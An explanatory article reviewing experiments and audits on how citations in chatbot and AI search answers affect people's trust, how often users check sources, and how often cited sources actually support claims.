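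References raised trust by about 0.09 points, more than enough to offset the AI penalty. To test whether the quality of the references mattered, Li and Aral replaced one reference in each of seven answers, five with broken links and two with links to irrelevant pages. Trust fell by 0.021 points (standard error 0.014), so the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.05 to +0.01. At the low end of that interval, a bad link would have cancelled about half of the benefit of having references. The answers kept their other references, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

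The other two answers already had faulty references when Google produced them. One was the vaccine answer, and the other was supposed to list ways for governments to fight inflation. The inflation answer included measures against deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation." Adding references still significantly raised trust in it.

People with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but not detectably longer on answers with a bad link. They also spent more time on the first answer they saw, yet those whose first answer had a bad link didn't trust it detectably less. The researchers counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions, so the counts don't show how many people opened a source.

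Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence, but nobody saw green, the high-confidence color, without orange. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. If about half of the highlighted answers had only orange and the rest had both colors, the averages in the table imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while the two colors together hardly changed it. Some of the drop in trust was probably justified, because some of the orange claims conflicted with what Google had found.

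The feedback percentages were random numbers unrelated to the quality of the answers, from 65% to 95% in the positive version and from 5% to 35% in the negative one. Even so, the gap in trust between the two versions was ten times the estimated effect of a bad reference. Google's explanation, which mentioned the strengths and limitations of AI search, made no detectable difference overall.

### Citations chosen at random

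Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations, including irrelevant ones, affect people's trust in an answer. In the study, 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others saw links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

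Trust averaged 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, or about 0.13 points higher than with no citation.

The experiment by Ding and colleagues gives only weak evidence for their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the remaining 0.13 points is about 0.1, even if we treat ten ratings from one person as independent, so the true effect could be zero. The experiment gives better evidence that relevant citations raise trust, and that people responded at least somewhat to whether citations were relevant.

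Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%, and they trusted those answers less. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to check, so seeing an odd address may have lowered people's trust, or people may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Ding and colleagues had expected doubters to check more, on the theory that people monitor someone less when they trust them. People who checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's next few answers any less, which suggests that either they didn't notice the problem or it didn't bother them much.

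### When sources reduced reliance on wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help people reject errors. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions and replies from a made-up chatbot called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources.

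Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made people follow wrong answers less often and right answers more often, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. Sources therefore improved appropriate reliance, which AI labels haven't clearly done.

Source quality probably explains much of the difference from the other two experiments. Kim and colleagues had checked that their sources contained correct, high-quality information, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). So when Theta was wrong, its own source could reveal the mistake. In Li and Aral's experiment, the answers were mostly sound, so a valid link would usually have confirmed them. Ding and colleagues didn't score the answers as right or wrong.

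How useful sources were also depended on the question. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked, for example, whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, which readers can check in a minute with a good source. One of Li and Aral's queries was whether gun control reduces crime, which is too complex to settle with a single page.

The results may not conflict. If sources raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, average trust will rise when most answers are right. Li and Aral's participants could have become better at judging answers even if their average trust rose, although their indifference to bad links makes this less likely.

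The share of people who open a source matters too. Suppose people follow 60% of wrong answers when there are no sources. When there are sources, people who don't open them follow 65%, because the answer looks better supported, and people who do open them follow 30%. If a share k open a source, then

share of wrong answers followed = 0.65 × (1 − k) + 0.30 × k

In this invented example, if 10% of people open a source, the group follows 61.5% of wrong answers, slightly more than without sources. If 25% open one, the group follows about 56%. Sources here reduce overreliance only if more than about 14% of people open them.

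Warren and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on at least one source 22% to 28% of the time, and suspect that the credibility of the sources mattered more than the content of the pages. Credibility could explain why people followed more right answers, but it less easily explains why they followed fewer wrong ones, unless the names or addresses of the sources hinted that an answer was wrong.

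### How many people check

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, nearly all said they check AI answers at least occasionally; 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included searching online and looking at the sources the AI provided. Studies that recorded users' behavior have less consistent results, partly because they define checking differently.

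| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking on at least one source | 22–28% of the time |
| Yazan and colleagues | Visiting a non-AI website for all six questions | 41% of people |
| Biswas and Lin | Asking the chatbot for support, or disputing its answer | 28.7% of relevant replies |
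| Warren and colleagues, on fact-checks | Opening both evidence documents for all eight claims | 64% of people |

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people visited while answering six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, with links. Eighty-two people visited at least one non-AI website for every question, and 63 never visited one.

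Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, while whether the answer was right made no detectable difference. When people did check, they rarely used the citations, and the chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. A "Web Search" button below the chatbot probably drew some people away from the links, but the result suggests that readers who want to verify an answer may prefer to start their own search.

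In everyday conversations, a chatbot may use a phrase such as "according to the agency's official notice", which can make a claim sound sourced without giving the reader a link to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. Among chatbot replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a relevant response from the user, 31.9% used wording that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

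The real gap is probably smaller. In a small check, the software that detected these phrases was correct about two-thirds of the time, and saved conversations can lose links that users saw. The conversations also date from 2023 to 2025, so they may not reflect how often current chatbots provide links.

Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their relevant replies. The records don't show whether they clicked on links or searched elsewhere, so this figure leaves out anyone who checked without mentioning it. It also includes people who only asked "Are you sure?" and so relied on the system that may have made the mistake.

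### What readers find when they open a source

A reader who opens the link may not find the claim there. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get AI search tools to cite them, describes a 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues in which about 11% of 98,020 individual claims didn't have enough support in their sources. Problems with retrieving pages and judging support make this figure uncertain.

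Other audits give much worse figures, partly because they measure different things. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, mentions one audit in which sources fully supported only 51.5% of cited statements, and another in which up to 90% of medical responses lacked full support. A figure for whole responses will look worse than a figure for single claims, because one unsupported claim is enough for a response to lack full support. If each claim has an 89% chance of being supported and the claims are independent, about 90% of responses with 20 claims will contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89²⁰).

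Some cited links don't lead to a readable page. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes another audit, by Allaham and Diakopoulos, in which software couldn't collect text from 27.1% of cited addresses because the pages were inaccessible, removed or not text. A person could still watch a cited video, so the share of links that don't work for readers is lower. A detection program classified about 16% of the pages it could read as AI-generated. If that is right, some readers who check an AI's claim are comparing it with other AI writing.

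Checking whether a source supports a claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Citations are most useful for catching errors when the AI has misread a good source, as with the vaccine answer. If the AI has accurately repeated a mistake from a bad source, a reader who opens the link and finds the passage can become more convinced that the false claim is true.

Yazan and colleagues chose questions for which a web search turned up this kind of misleading material. One question was which global investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund focused on India in 2025. The correct answer was none, but some online stories matched part of the description, such as the right year with the wrong kind of company. The chatbot answered BlackRock, and to reject that answer, a reader had to notice that a plausible page didn't meet every condition.

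This may help explain why people who visited more non-AI websites weren't detectably more accurate. People who consulted more AI tools were somewhat more accurate overall, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to use those tools, so other differences between users could explain the higher accuracy.

### Putting the evidence next to the answer

Opening a link takes people away from the answer and often leaves them searching a long page for one sentence. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who preferred sources that expanded within the chat and showed the excerpt supporting a claim. One said they might not check a source if they were in a rush. Another had followed links to websites that didn't exist.

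In the same researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, source icons on replies had only small effects on people's impressions. Participants saw a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources. The result therefore shows how people react to seeing sources, but not whether using them helps people catch errors.

In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, researchers showed 208 people eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict of true or false and two short documents that participants could click to read without leaving the page. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants could use its verdict or choose to do more research.

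Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether people who used a wrong verdict missed the important passage, misunderstood it, or noticed the conflict and sided with the AI anyway.

The study also can't show how much the evidence helped, because every participant had access to it. Conditions were unusually favorable for checking, too. Participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the study, and the instructions described the documents as reasonably reliable. Rejecting the AI was easy because participants could ask for more research without having to find the right answer. Someone using a chatbot at work may have less time and may need to decide immediately.

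Adding the AI's explanation made people less likely to read the evidence. About 83% of people without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. The explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, so the drop in reading did no detectable harm in this experiment. But in everyday use, a persuasive summary could discourage people from opening the source and finding that the summary is wrong.

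A short excerpt avoids some of this problem because it shows the source's own words, but it can still mislead if the AI chooses which words to show. One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from an internet meme that misrepresented a longer passage, which said this only of badly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could generate as much energy as it took to build in three years or less. An AI that selects its own excerpts could leave out the same context, and a reader who checked only the excerpt would find that it matched the claim exactly.
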